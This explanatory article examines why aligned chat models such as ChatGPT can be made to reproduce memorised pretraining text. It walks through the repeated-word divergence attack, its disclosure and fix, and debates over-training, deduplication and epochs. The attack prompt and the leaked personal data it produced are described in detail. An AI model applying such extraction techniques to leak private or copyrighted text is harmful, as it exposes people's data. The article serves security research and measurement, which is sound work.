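# Why aligned chat models can still be made to leak their pretraining data

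## How models memorise text and what chat training changes

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, most of it collected from the web, and it can sometimes reproduce passages word for word. Some of these passages contain private details or copyrighted prose, so security researchers and lawyers take an interest. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT are trained further and then rarely reproduce training text in ordinary use. Yet Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, got ChatGPT to output thousands of passages from the web by asking it to repeat a single word. Their explanations, which they presented as speculative, rest on a few facts about how developers train and test such models.

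### Tokens, epochs and packed documents

Language models process text as tokens, which are often whole common words and otherwise fragments of words. Developers fix the list of possible tokens before training begins. Meta's Llama 3 models have a list of about 128 thousand tokens, according to *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025). Given the text so far, the model assigns each token on the list a probability of coming next. In an example from *Out of One, Many* (2022), "home" should get a high probability after "Can you come" and "bananas" a low one, and changing "come" to "eat" reverses the two. To produce text, the software picks a token, appends it and runs the model again. It may always pick the most likely token (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling).

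The probability that a model produces one particular passage is then a product. For a prompt $p$ and a passage of $\ell$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_\ell$,

$$P(y \mid p) = P(y_1 \mid p) \times P(y_2 \mid p, y_1) \times \cdots \times P(y_\ell \mid p, y_1, \dots, y_{\ell-1}).$$

Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers behind its predictions, to give a higher probability to the token that came next in the training text. A model with only this training is called a base model. Base models sometimes recite their training text, which *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes as hardly surprising, since the training objective rewards it.

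An epoch is one complete pass over the training data. Developers usually give some sources more weight than others, so a model can go through one part of its data several times without finishing another. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which was trained for 3.4 epochs on Wikipedia but only 0.44 on its share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Duplicated documents also cause repetition. A standard software licence appears on so many web pages that a model can train on it hundreds of times in one epoch. Developers remove some of these copies, but they often compare whole documents, which misses paragraphs repeated across otherwise different pages. Extra epochs increase the model's exposure to all the text they cover, including pages that appear only once in the data.

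Documents vary in length, but pretraining uses sequences of one fixed length, so developers join the documents end to end and cut the stream into equal pieces, a practice called packing. GPT-3's pieces were 2,048 tokens long. A piece may hold several short documents or, as *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026) points out, an arbitrary slice from the middle of a long one. An end-of-text token separates the documents. It is one of a few special tokens, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as carrying structure and no linguistic content.

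GPT-3's training sequences could contain several unrelated documents, and nothing stopped the model from using an earlier document to predict a later one. The end-of-text token between documents was the only signal that the earlier text was no longer relevant. A model trained this way learns to ignore the text before the token and to predict text typical of the start of a document.

Developers now differ in how they separate documents during pretraining. The pipeline in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) still joins documents with a single end token and cuts them into sequences of 16 thousand tokens, but it also confines attention (the operation by which a model draws information from earlier tokens) to the current document. According to *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, developers apply this restriction in a long-context stage, where a sequence can be longer than a typical book,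 but models process over 95% of their pretraining tokens in sequences of 8,192 tokens or fewer. How much a model relies on the end-of-text token to separate documents may therefore vary, and OpenAI has not published the training recipe for ChatGPT.

Some models also have a start token, often abbreviated BOS for "beginning of sequence". Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *What Makes Position Zero Special?* that LLaMA and Mistral models put it first in every sequence, while Qwen and Pythia models do not. Pretraining typically needs only a start token or an end token, not both, according to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025). Nasr and colleagues accordingly treat LLaMA's start token as the counterpart of OpenAI's end-of-text token, and experiments on LLaMA rely on that analogy.

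### From base model to chat model

A base model only continues text. Given a question it may answer, or it may write nine more questions, as if it were completing an exam paper. Developers make an assistant of it in two further stages. Instruction tuning trains the model on requests paired with suitable responses. Training on human preferences then pushes it towards answers that people rate highly under the developer's guidelines, which include turning down certain requests. The result is a chat model, and "aligned" here means that a model has gone through this training and nothing grander. (The 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues deliberately offers no formal definition, because companies mean different things by the word and disclose little about their methods.)

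An instruct model is tuned to follow instructions but not for conversation. The most relevant one here is OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which researchers often compare with ChatGPT because OpenAI never released the underlying base model. The instruct model is not a true base model, though, because it has also had some tuning.

A chat model still predicts the next token. It can hold a conversation because of the chat template, a fixed format that combines the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the assistant's replies into one sequence, with markers to show whose turn it is. Templates differ between developers. PLaMo 2's uses one dedicated separator token, for example, while an OpenAI format cited in the *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) uses two. In every case the chat service inserts the markers itself, and the model starts writing right after the marker that opens the assistant's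 turn.

That format is the first of two obstacles to extracting training text from the model. With a base model, a user can supply a few words from a web page and let it continue the text. A chat model begins its reply after the assistant's marker, so the user cannot make it continue from an arbitrary point in someone else's text. Nasr and colleagues gave ChatGPT five random tokens from Wikipedia and asked it to write them down and continue. In the example they print, it copied the five tokens and then asked how it could help.

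The other obstacle is that the model may decline to continue the text. The same researchers gave ChatGPT the opening of a description of the BBC, which broke off at "The total number of staff is", and asked it to continue. It replied that the user had not provided complete information about the staff. Its output under a different prompt showed that it had memorised the passage, so an evasive answer is weak evidence about what the weights contain.

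### Memorisation and extraction

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, which is a fact about the model, from extraction, which is a fact about its outputs. A model has memorised a passage if its weights hold the passage in some form, and somebody extracts the passage by getting the model to output it. Nobody can yet read stored passages directly off the weights, so researchers mostly infer memorisation from successful extraction. Failure to extract a passage does not show that the model hasn't memorised it.

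Researchers test for memorisation in two standard ways. Suppose the training data contains a prefix $p$ followed by a passage $x$. The passage is discoverably memorised if the model outputs $x$ when prompted with $p$. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, use the example "My phone number is 555-6789", where the tester supplies the first four words and checks whether the model completes the number. This test requires a copy of the training data. The passage is extractably memorised if someone without access to the training data, such as an outsider using a commercial product, can find any prompt that makes the model output $x$.

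Discoverable memorisation depends heavily on how much of the true prefix the tester supplies. Carlini and colleagues tested a 6-billion-parameter model from the open GPT-Neo family and recovered 33% of test passages with 50 tokens of prefix and 65% with 450. They had chosen a sample with many duplicated passages, so these rates are higher than for the training set as a whole, where estimates are nearer 1%. The chance of recovery also rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies in the training data and with the logarithm of model size.

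The two measures overlap only partly. Nasr and colleagues compared them on the same GPT-Neo model, using 16,647 sequences from its training data. Of the 5,010 discoverable sequences, the model also produced 1,799 (36%) when prompted with random snippets of Wikipedia, over several hundred billion tokens of output. The random prompts also drew out 618 sequences that the true prefixes had not. The researchers suspect this is because the true-prefix test used greedy decoding, so it counted a passage only if the model's most likely continuation reproduced it.

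### Fifty tokens and a stand-in for the training data

Short phrases such as "I am" can match the training data by chance, so researchers by convention count text as memorised only if at least 50 consecutive tokens, or about 37 words, match the source verbatim. Under the product formula above, a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would produce a given ten-token passage by luck about once in a thousand tries, and a given fifty-token passage about once in $10^{15}$.

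Nasr and colleagues chose the figure of 50 tokens by experiment. They looked for shared wording among news articles written after the largest public training sets were released, found no overlap longer than 25 tokens apart from direct quotations, and doubled that length to be safe. They concede that the exact number is "somewhat arbitrary", but report that the models' ranking did not change at 40 or 100 tokens.

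Shorter matches are less reliable evidence of memorisation. One of ChatGPT's outputs in that study included the ten-token phrase "I mean, it was dark, but", which occurs in public training data but which anybody might write. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, using OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. When prompted with Wikipedia passages, the model produced the correct next ten tokens for 7.54% of those in its training data. It did so about a quarter as often for comparable passages outside that data, which it could not have memorised, so roughly one in four of the apparent extractions was a false positive.

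A prompt can also reveal the answer, since a capable model will repeat a sentence when told to, whether or not it has memorised it. Cooper raises both problems with a recent claim based on five-word matches.

Even a 50-token match does not prove that a model memorised the text. Carlini and colleagues gave their test passages to GPT-2, an older model trained on a different dataset, and it completed about 6% of them correctly, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Most of the passages GPT-2 completed were number sequences, repeated tokens or stock phrases. Nasr and colleagues therefore also discarded strings with too little variety. Cooper and colleagues would go further and require every claim of memorisation to clear a threshold set by testing the model on comparable text from outside its training data.

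These checks need training data to match the model's output against, but OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's training data secret. As a stand-in, Nasr and colleagues merged four large public training sets (The Pile, RefinedWeb, RedPajama and Dolma) into a 9-terabyte corpus. Scanning all of it for every query would have been too slow, so they built a suffix array, an alphabetical index of the text starting at every position. For the word "banana", the index lists the endings "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana" in that order. Any string that occurs in the text begins one of these endings, so a search can start in the middle of the list, discard the half that cannot contain the string and repeat. Doubling the corpus adds only one step. The index took up 45 terabytes, and the whole evaluation took three weeks on a large server.

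The emission rate is the share of a model's output tokens that lie in 50-token sequences copied from the corpus. If a model writes 1,000 tokens and 60 of them form one copied passage, the rate is 6%. A model that repeatedly produced the same passage would have a very high rate but reveal almost none of the corpus, so researchers also count distinct passages.

For ChatGPT, both figures are lower bounds because they exclude text memorised from sources outside the four datasets and copies with one word changed every few lines. To see how much the corpus missed, Nasr and colleagues searched Google by hand for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs. They found 150 on the web, compared with 70 in the corpus, partly because the hand search also accepted nearly verbatim matches. Matching can also overcount memorisation, since a match shows that a passage is public but does not strictly prove that OpenAI trained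 on it. However, a 50-token match in varied prose is unlikely to be a coincidence.

### Three explanations

There are three proposed explanations for why a chat model stores training text and later outputs it. The first is that ChatGPT leaks so much because it was trained on the same text many times. The second is that a long run of one repeated word acts like an end-of-text token, so the model continues as if a new document had begun. The third is that chat training hides the base model's behaviour and memory without removing them.

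The epoch explanation covers how text is stored in the weights, but not why repeating a word should release it. The end-of-text explanation covers release only in part, because a model that begins a new document need not begin one it has memorised. The base-model explanation also mainly concerns release. It explains why memorised text remains after chat training, though not how that text got into the weights. All three could be true together. A model might go through its data twenty times, still hold all the memorised text after chat training, and leak none of it until somebody found a prompt that got past the chat format.

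## ChatGPT and the repeated word, 2023

Nasr and colleagues first gave ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells to developers as gpt-3.5-turbo, the random-snippet test they had used on open models. They reworded it as a request to copy the snippet and continue. In 50 million tokens of output, they measured an emission rate of 0.02%, or about 10,000 copied tokens. That is at most 200 separate passages of the minimum length. With random Wikipedia snippets, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct reached 0.85%, about 40 times as much.

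The low figure could mean that ChatGPT had memorised very little, or that it had memorised a great deal but chat training kept it from reproducing the text. Small models memorise less than large ones, so the first explanation would make sense if ChatGPT were much smaller than the open models. OpenAI has not disclosed ChatGPT's size, but the researchers thought it performed far too well to be that small. To test the second explanation, they needed a prompt that made the model stop acting as an assistant.

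### What the model did

Milad Nasr had come across such a prompt by accident, while working on an unrelated paper. It asked ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever, and included the word fifty times. ChatGPT repeated the word several hundred times, then switched to unrelated text. Cooper, who co-wrote the study, reports in the dissertation *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) that the model diverged like this almost every time. The unrelated text was often nonsense, but a small part of it matched the corpus word for word. One run with "poem" ended in the email signature of a real company founder, including a mobile number and an email address.

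The researchers printed a full transcript of another run, in which the repeated word was "book". After the repetitions, ChatGPT produced a series of blog-style reviews of fantasy novels. One sentence in the output, listing an author's books, also appears in public training data and is too long and specific to match by chance. A later plot summary describes a heroine torn between "Fowler and a soldier named Fowler", which looks like the model's own mistake. The copied and invented text appeared together in the same style, so a reader without the corpus would have had trouble telling them apart.

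Overall, the repeated word raised ChatGPT's emission rate about 150-fold, to roughly 3%. The rest of the output was still something other than verbatim training text, at least as far as the corpus could show. (If the several hundred repetitions count as output, the rate for the text after them is higher.)

### What came out

In 2023 the researchers reported extracting more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages with $200 of queries. In 2025 Nasr and colleagues gave the count as 27,171. Most passages were short, but several hundred exceeded 1,000 characters. The longest, a website's terms of service, had more than 4,000.

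The leaked passages came from all over the web. The researchers list paragraphs from novels, the whole of Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", the abstract of a paper in *Nature*, references from hundreds of other papers, scraps of JavaScript and an alphabetical list of countries. Some outputs were random strings, such as a bitcoin address, which no model could plausibly have guessed. In a few cases ChatGPT had spliced together two memorised texts, such as two common software licences. For *Google Researchers’ Attack Prompts ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*, a 404 Media reporter independently searched for the published passages and found them on sites including CNN, Goodreads, fan wikis and the programming site Stack Overflow.

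The repeated word somewhat influenced the subject of the leaked text. The novels and poems appeared after "book" and "poem", and pornographic or violent text was more likely after sexual or violent words. This is a little hard to reconcile with the strictest form of the end-of-text explanation, because a model that ignored everything before the new document would be no more likely to produce poems after "poem" than after any other word. Either the reset was incomplete or the prompt affected the output in some other way.

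The choice of word had an even larger effect on the amount of text released. "Company" released over 164 times as much memorised text as "know", although both are common, single-token English words (longer words did not work at all). The researchers traced the difference to how often each word made the model diverge and how much training text followed when it did. Divergence and leakage are therefore separate events, so explaining why the model diverges does not automatically explain why it leaks training data.

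Personal information was common in the output, though how common depends on the definition. In 2023 the researchers used search patterns and a language model to check 15,000 outputs for details such as names, birthdays, addresses, phone numbers and social media handles, then looked up each candidate in the corpus. They found memorised personal information in 16.9% of the outputs. For the 2025 count, Nasr and colleagues used automated tools to look only for phone numbers and email addresses, and found them in 1,455 of 15,309 outputs (9.5%). They warn that such tools make mistakes.

 

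Neither figure strictly measures memorisation, because names and phone numbers are much shorter than the 50-token standard. The complete email signatures are stronger evidence.

### How much was left

ChatGPT emitted over 93% of the memorised passages only once and another 4% twice. When nearly everything in a catch is new, most of the stock is probably still uncaught, and ecologists have a simple way to put a number on this. Suppose they mark 100 fish in a lake, return later and catch 50, of which five carry marks. Marked fish make up a tenth of the second catch, so the lake should hold about 1,000. In general, with $N$ fish marked, $K$ caught later and $L$ of those already marked, the estimate is

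$$\frac{N \times K}{L}.$$

The method assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch, but a model produces some memorised passages far more readily than others. The easy ones come up repeatedly, which inflates $L$ and makes the estimated total too small. The researchers therefore used a method developed by I. J. Good and Alan Turing, which uses the number of passages that have appeared once, twice and so on to predict the chance that the next passage will be new.

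The attack recovered a few megabytes of training data from ChatGPT. "Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models" puts a lower bound of 1.5 million on the number of distinct 50-token sequences that could be extracted, but calls this "likely an exceptionally poor estimate". On the open model GPT-Neo 6B, the same method's estimate stabilized only after about 500 million extracted sequences, and the attack had produced less than a thousandth of that from ChatGPT. The paper estimates that if ChatGPT's output followed the same curve as GPT-Neo's, the total would be hundreds of millions of sequences, or about a gigabyte of text. That assumption may well be wrong, since the two models differ in size and training.

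### Three times the base model?

In 2025 Nasr and colleagues wrote that ChatGPT, once it diverged, emitted training text three times as often as "the base gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct model". If a diverged chat model merely falls back on its base model's behaviour, as the base-model explanation holds, it should leak about as much as the base model. If it leaks three times as much, something else must be adding to the leak.

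However, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is not a base model, and the researchers have described it inconsistently. In 2023 they called it "still aligned", but much closer to a base model than ChatGPT because it was not conversational. Two years later they called it "not aligned" in one place and instruction-tuned in others. OpenAI said it trained the model "similarly" to its earlier Instruct models, according to The Decoder, an AI news site, and gave few other details. If that tuning suppressed some memorised text, the true base model would have an emission rate higher than 0.85%, and the ratio would shrink.

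The two models also received different prompts. The instruct model got snippets of Wikipedia, while ChatGPT got a prompt the researchers had chosen because it released training text. A fairer test would give both models the repeated word and compare what followed. The researchers did make the instruct model repeat words, but they reported how soon it stopped repeating and gave no emission rate for the text that came next. They also could not easily have given ChatGPT the instruct model's test. OpenAI's *gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct* page lists the model as working only with an older interface that completes plain text, not with the chat interface.

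The size of the ratio is itself uncertain. The published multiple works out as

$$\frac{0.02\% \times 150}{0.85\%} = \frac{3.0\%}{0.85\%} \approx 3.5.$$

Cooper's dissertation also puts the repeated-word figure at "nearly 3%", but describes it as the share of its training data that ChatGPT has memorised. The figure is an emission rate, which does not measure that share.

But the 2025 paper also reports a second, smaller test, with about 1,000 completions from each model, in which the instruct model's emission rate was 2.48%. In the same test, a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had fine-tuned to complete text had a rate of 16.87%, which Nasr and colleagues describe as 5.9 times the rate achieved with the repeated word. That implies a repeated-word rate of about 2.9%, which is close to the 3% above but only about 1.2 times the instruct model's 2.48%. The 1.2 ratio is calculated from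 the paper's figures and does not appear in either version of it.

| | Large samples | About 1,000 completions per model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, ordinary prompts | 0.02% | 0.08% |
| Instruct model, ordinary prompts | 0.85% | 2.48% |
| ChatGPT, repeated word | 3.0% (0.02% × 150) | 2.9% (16.87% ÷ 5.9) |
| Repeated word relative to instruct model | 3.5 | 1.2 |

The repeated-word rate is nearly the same across the columns, so nearly all the disagreement comes from the instruct model. The smaller sample probably wasn't a fluke. About 48 of the instruct model's completions contained memorised text, but a true rate of 0.85%, with copied passages of the same length, would have produced about 16. A difference in set-up is more likely. Completion length may be one such difference, since a short completion leaves less room for a 50-token match, but this is a guess.

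The 0.02% from 50 million tokens is a better baseline than ChatGPT's 0.08%, which is much weaker evidence because it is based on about three completions. Using 0.08% would cut the estimated effect of the repeated word from 150-fold to about 36-fold.

The lower ratio is also uncertain, because the 2.9% probably comes from the original repeated-word experiment, which used a different set-up from the instruct model's test. Whatever raised the instruct model's rate in that smaller test might have raised ChatGPT's repeated-word rate too, which would make the ratio higher than 1.2. The ratio also depends on which word ChatGPT repeats. In the strongest configuration, ChatGPT copied over 5% of its output verbatim, about six times the instruct model's lower rate and twice its higher one. With a word like "know", ChatGPT's rate would have been far below the instruct model's.

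The smaller test included a base model, Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had no chat training. Its emission rate on ordinary Wikipedia prompts was 4.11%, well above the 2.9% for ChatGPT with the repeated-word prompt. Llama 2 is a different model with different training data, so its rate cannot be used to estimate that of ChatGPT's own base model. Still, a large base model can reach a rate of 3% without any special prompt.

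Emission rates are a poor guide to how much a model has memorised. RedPajama 7B, an open model, emits almost twice as many memorised tokens as LLaMA 65B, yet Nasr and colleagues extracted slightly more distinct passages from LLaMA. Cooper plots the number of distinct passages against the total extracted, and the curves for OpenAI's two models, ChatGPT and the instruct model, rise at a similar rate. This is consistent with the two models having memorised much the same text but differing in how readily they produce it. The instruct model could also complete most of the long passages that the researchers had extracted from ChatGPT.

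The "three times" figure is too uncertain to show that chat training made the leak worse. The finding to explain is that ChatGPT emits about a fortieth as much training text as the instruct model in ordinary use, but at least about as much once it diverges. Outsiders may not be able to narrow the range because OpenAI's *Deprecations* page scheduled the instruct model's shutdown for 28 September 2026.

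### Disclosure and fix

Nasr noticed the odd behaviour on 11 July 2023. At the end of that month, the researchers ran a first analysis and found long stretches of ChatGPT's output in The Pile, one of the public training sets. They sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August, waited the 90 days customary in computer security, and published on 28 November. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users by then, and as far as the researchers knew, none of them had noticed the problem. The standard tests for memorisation would have missed it too, since they had produced the reassuring figure of 0.02%.

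ChatGPT refused the prompt when 404 Media tried it at publication. Soon afterwards, it was flagging such requests as a violation of its terms and content policy, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service*.

The researchers distinguished between an exploit and a vulnerability. Suppose a website passes whatever visitors type straight to its database, so that anyone who types a deletion command can erase the records. Blocking that command stops the exploit, but the database will still run others. In ChatGPT's case, the exploit was the repeated word, which can be stopped by filtering prompts or training the model to refuse. The vulnerabilities were that the model had memorised training text and that it could diverge, and a prompt filter changes neither. In 2025 Nasr and colleagues confirmed that the attack no longer worked but wrote that the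 general problem of divergence remained. Their best guess was that ChatGPT had memorised so much because OpenAI had over-trained it, training it on the same text many times.

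## Models trained on the same text many times

Nasr and colleagues suggest that a model serving a huge number of people should be small to keep costs down, but that a small model needs very long training to perform well. Good text is scarce, so the developer trains on the same text many times, and the model memorises more of it. Researchers have strong evidence that repetition increases memorisation, but much less evidence that OpenAI repeated its text.

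### Small models and long training

A developer pays for a model once to train it and again whenever somebody uses it. For $N$ parameters (the model's weights) and $D$ training tokens, the number of arithmetic operations in training is roughly

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

an approximation that Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) use in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. The same training budget can therefore buy a large model with few tokens or a small model with many. The best-performing model for a given budget gets about 20 tokens per parameter, which researchers call compute-optimal. By that rule, Muennighoff and colleagues note, a model with 530 billion parameters would need 11 trillion tokens.

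Over-training means deliberately going past that point. Meta trained its LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, or about 286 per parameter. Nasr and colleagues point out that it outperforms a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens. By the formula above, the two take about the same computation to train ($8.4 \times 10^{22}$ operations against $7.8 \times 10^{22}$), but the smaller one needs only about half as much to generate each token. With ChatGPT's traffic, this would soon save more computation than training used.

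### From long training to repeated text

Nasr and colleagues then argue that such long training requires many epochs, because the web holds a limited amount of high-quality text. Concern about running out of text was common in 2023. Muennighoff and colleagues cite an estimate that developers would exhaust high-quality English text by 2024 if models kept growing.

However, 286 tokens per parameter does not show that Meta repeated any text. Dolma, one of the public datasets in Nasr and colleagues' corpus, holds 3 trillion tokens, which is more than LLaMA-2 needed for a single pass. Meta later trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. Still, a developer who filters strictly for quality has less text and may well repeat what is left.

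A developer does have some incentive to repeat text, because the first few repeats are nearly as useful as new text. Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models to measure this. They judged each model by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. For $U$ different tokens and $R$ epochs, they estimate that the training is worth as much as one pass over

$$D' = U + 15\,U\left(1 - e^{-(R-1)/15}\right)$$

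tokens of fresh text. Four epochs are worth about 3.7 passes over fresh text and 16 epochs about 10.5, while no number of epochs is worth more than 16. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model of the same size that had seen 178 billion different tokens once.

Repeated text stays useful for even more epochs when a model is over-trained. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, looked for the number of epochs at which repeated tokens are on average worth half as much as fresh ones. It was four to five for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter and about ten for models trained on 300, which is close to LLaMA-2's ratio. The models in this experiment had at most 361 million parameters, so the numbers may not carry over to commercial models.

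Neither study measured extraction. A developer who watches only the loss would see little reason to stop after one epoch and would not notice if the model was memorising more.

### Copies multiplied by epochs

Epochs multiply the duplicates already in the data. If a page has ten copies in the training set and the developer makes four passes, the model sees it 40 times. A page with one copy gets four exposures. Carlini and colleagues found that the chance of recovering a passage rises steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies. If epochs count in the same way as copies, then

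$$\log(10 \times 4) = \log 10 + \log 4,$$

and four epochs raise that chance by about the same amount for every page, whether it has one copy or a hundred. (This cannot hold at the extremes, since no chance exceeds 100%.)

But a second epoch may have less effect than a second copy within one epoch. Results in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026) suggest this for models that forecast sequences of numbers, using test sequences that researchers planted in the training data a known number of times. This is weak evidence about language models, but the effect is plausible because a model partly forgets a page before seeing it again in the next epoch.

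*Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) recommends that an epoch last at least as long as the model retains what it learned from a sample, because an earlier repeat adds little except over-memorisation. It measures retention by the model's loss, not by verbatim output. If verbatim memory behaves similarly, a model would memorise less of its training text from four passes over a trillion tokens than from four passes over a billion, because the repeats would be further apart.

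### The multi-epoch extraction test

To test their explanation, Nasr and colleagues needed models that differed almost only in their number of training epochs. Muennighoff and colleagues had already released such models, with 2.8 and 4.2 billion parameters, trained on parts of C4, a public collection of web pages. Models of the same size were trained on the same total number of tokens, which was 84 billion for the larger size. At that size, a model trained for one epoch saw 84 billion different tokens, while one trained for 44 epochs would see only about 1.9 billion.

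Nasr and colleagues prompted these models with random snippets of web text, as they had done with other models without chat training, and measured what share of each model's training set they could extract. The share grew as the number of epochs rose from one to 44, and it was similar for the two model sizes. It was always small, plotted on a scale that runs only to 0.02%.

The design separates the effect of repetition from that of over-training. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so none was over-trained, and models of the same size trained for the same length of time. Longer training therefore cannot explain the rise.

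Measuring leakage as a share of the training set is less helpful, because the training set shrinks as the number of epochs increases. If every model of the larger size leaked the same 380,000 tokens of distinct memorised text, that would be 0.02% of the 44-epoch model's training set but only 0.00045% of the one-epoch model's. The curve would rise 44-fold although no model leaked more than any other. A rising share does mean that any particular page in the training set is more likely to leak, which matters to the page's owner. But it does not show that the model leaks more text in total, and the epoch explanation is supposed to account for the large total leaked by ChatGPT. A plot of the number of passages extracted from each model would have been more informative.

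The highest epoch counts are also unrealistic. Muennighoff and colleagues report that the loss of their 44-epoch models started to rise midway through training, so no developer would want to release such a model. The part of the curve relevant to commercial products is probably between one and about ten epochs.

### LLaMA and OPT

Nasr and colleagues also compared model families that had received different amounts of training. OPT, a family of open models, was trained on fewer tokens than is compute-optimal, and LLaMA was trained on more. On random snippets, the emission rate was 0.094% for OPT 6.7B and 0.294% for LLaMA 7B, about three times as high. In a billion tokens of output, LLaMA produced nearly six times as many distinct memorised sequences as OPT.

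The researchers conclude that over-training increases leakage, but one problem with their comparison of LLaMA and OPT is that they could count only text that appeared in their corpus. That corpus included RedPajama, a dataset designed to reproduce LLaMA's training data, so they would have recognised more of LLaMA's memorised text than of OPT's. They discuss this kind of bias for Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B, whose counts of distinct memorised sequences differ thirteenfold, and think that gap is too wide for the corpus alone to explain, but the gap between LLaMA and OPT is less than half as wide.

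Model families can also differ this much when their training data is the same. Pythia 6.9B and GPT-Neo 6B were both trained on The Pile, all of which the researchers could search, yet Pythia's emission rate was 0.548% and GPT-Neo's was 0.220%. Since two models of similar size trained on the same data can differ by a factor of 2.5, the threefold difference between LLaMA and OPT is weak evidence for any single cause. Even if the length of training caused that difference, it would not show whether LLaMA had seen the same pages repeatedly.

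### Inserting passages a known number of times

Observational comparisons like these cannot separate the effect of repetition from other differences between models. A better method is to choose texts at random, insert each into the training data a set number of times and test which ones the model remembers. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Hubble*. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text, with book passages, invented biographies, benchmark questions and other material inserted. Each item appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, though some smaller sets used fewer levels. They first removed 7,540 documents that matched the inserted texts, so that the copy counts would be accurate. The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus in total.

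One of their tests uses only the model's loss to tell inserted texts from similar texts that they had left out. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. These are the scores for the 8-billion-parameter model with 500 billion training tokens:

| Copies inserted | Book passages | Biographies | Benchmark questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
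| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The effect of training on a passage grew from almost undetectable with one copy to unmistakable with 64. The test is more sensitive than extraction, since a model's loss on a passage can fall slightly before the model can reproduce it. For Wikipedia passages in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, Wei and colleagues detected an effect on the loss at four copies, but verbatim recall began to improve only at 16. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) likewise reports that memorising a passage takes more than a trivial number of repetitions.

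If an epoch counted as much as a copy, a page that occurs once would need about 16 epochs to reach that level, and a page with four copies would need four. A few epochs would therefore mostly affect pages that already have several copies, and would leave most unique pages below that level. But the threshold varies with model size. The larger Hubble models memorised text after fewer copies than the smaller ones, and ChatGPT may be larger than any of them.

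Corpus size affected the result too. Both corpora contained the same insertions, but with five times as much text around them, the model memorised less at the same number of copies on nearly every task. This is the clearest reason to keep over-training and repetition apart. Suppose a page has $k$ copies in a dataset of $U$ tokens, and a developer wants to train for $RU$ tokens. If the developer repeats the dataset $R$ times, the page appears $kR$ times in the whole run, or

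$$\frac{kR}{RU} = \frac{k}{U}$$

times per token of training. If the developer adds fresh text instead, that frequency falls to $k/(RU)$. Hubble's 1-billion-parameter model with 500 billion tokens was heavily over-trained, at more than 20 times the compute-optimal amount, but on fresh text. For any one passage, over-training of that kind reduces the risk. It also gives the model more passages to memorise, however, so the total could still grow, and Wei and colleagues measured only the texts they had inserted.

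Wei and colleagues also varied when the copies were inserted, using models with 1 billion parameters. When all the copies came in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them. When they all came in the last quarter, it had memorised more than a model trained on copies spread throughout. They suggest that developers put sensitive text early in training so that the model has time to forget it. Training for multiple epochs would defeat that precaution because each epoch repeats the whole dataset, so in a four-epoch run all the sensitive text appears again in the last quarter.

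### Deduplication

*FictionalQA* (2025) summarises earlier studies in which carefully removing duplicates from the training data reduced memorisation and often improved the model. However, Nasr and colleagues compared versions of Pythia that its developers had trained with and without deduplication, and found little difference in the total amount of extractable text. They estimated that it was about 5% lower for the deduplicated 1.4-billion-parameter model and virtually unchanged for the 6.9-billion-parameter one. The emission rate rose with deduplication, from 0.453% to 0.578% for the smaller model and from 0.548% to 0.596% for the larger.

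Nasr and colleagues attribute the small effect to coarse deduplication, which missed a lot of repeated text, and leave the higher emission rate unexplained. Extra epochs may also contribute. Deduplication makes a dataset smaller, so a training run of the same length has to repeat it more often. When Muennighoff and colleagues removed every sample that shared 100 characters with another, their dataset shrank from 178 billion tokens to 21 billion, and they needed four epochs to reach their target of 84 billion. In such a run, exposures to a page that had 50 copies still fall from 50 to four, but a page that was already unique appears four times instead of once.

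*Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2025) found that deduplication reduced memorisation when models were prompted with the true openings of training passages. But the protection was incomplete, since an attacker who varied the prompts and queried several saved versions of the same model could still extract more than any single attack did.

### What epochs can explain about ChatGPT

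OpenAI has not disclosed how many epochs it used for GPT-3.5. Its predecessor GPT-3, the closest disclosed case, made several passes over Wikipedia but less than one over its share of Common Crawl. If ChatGPT was trained on most of its web text many times, OpenAI had changed its practice considerably since GPT-3.

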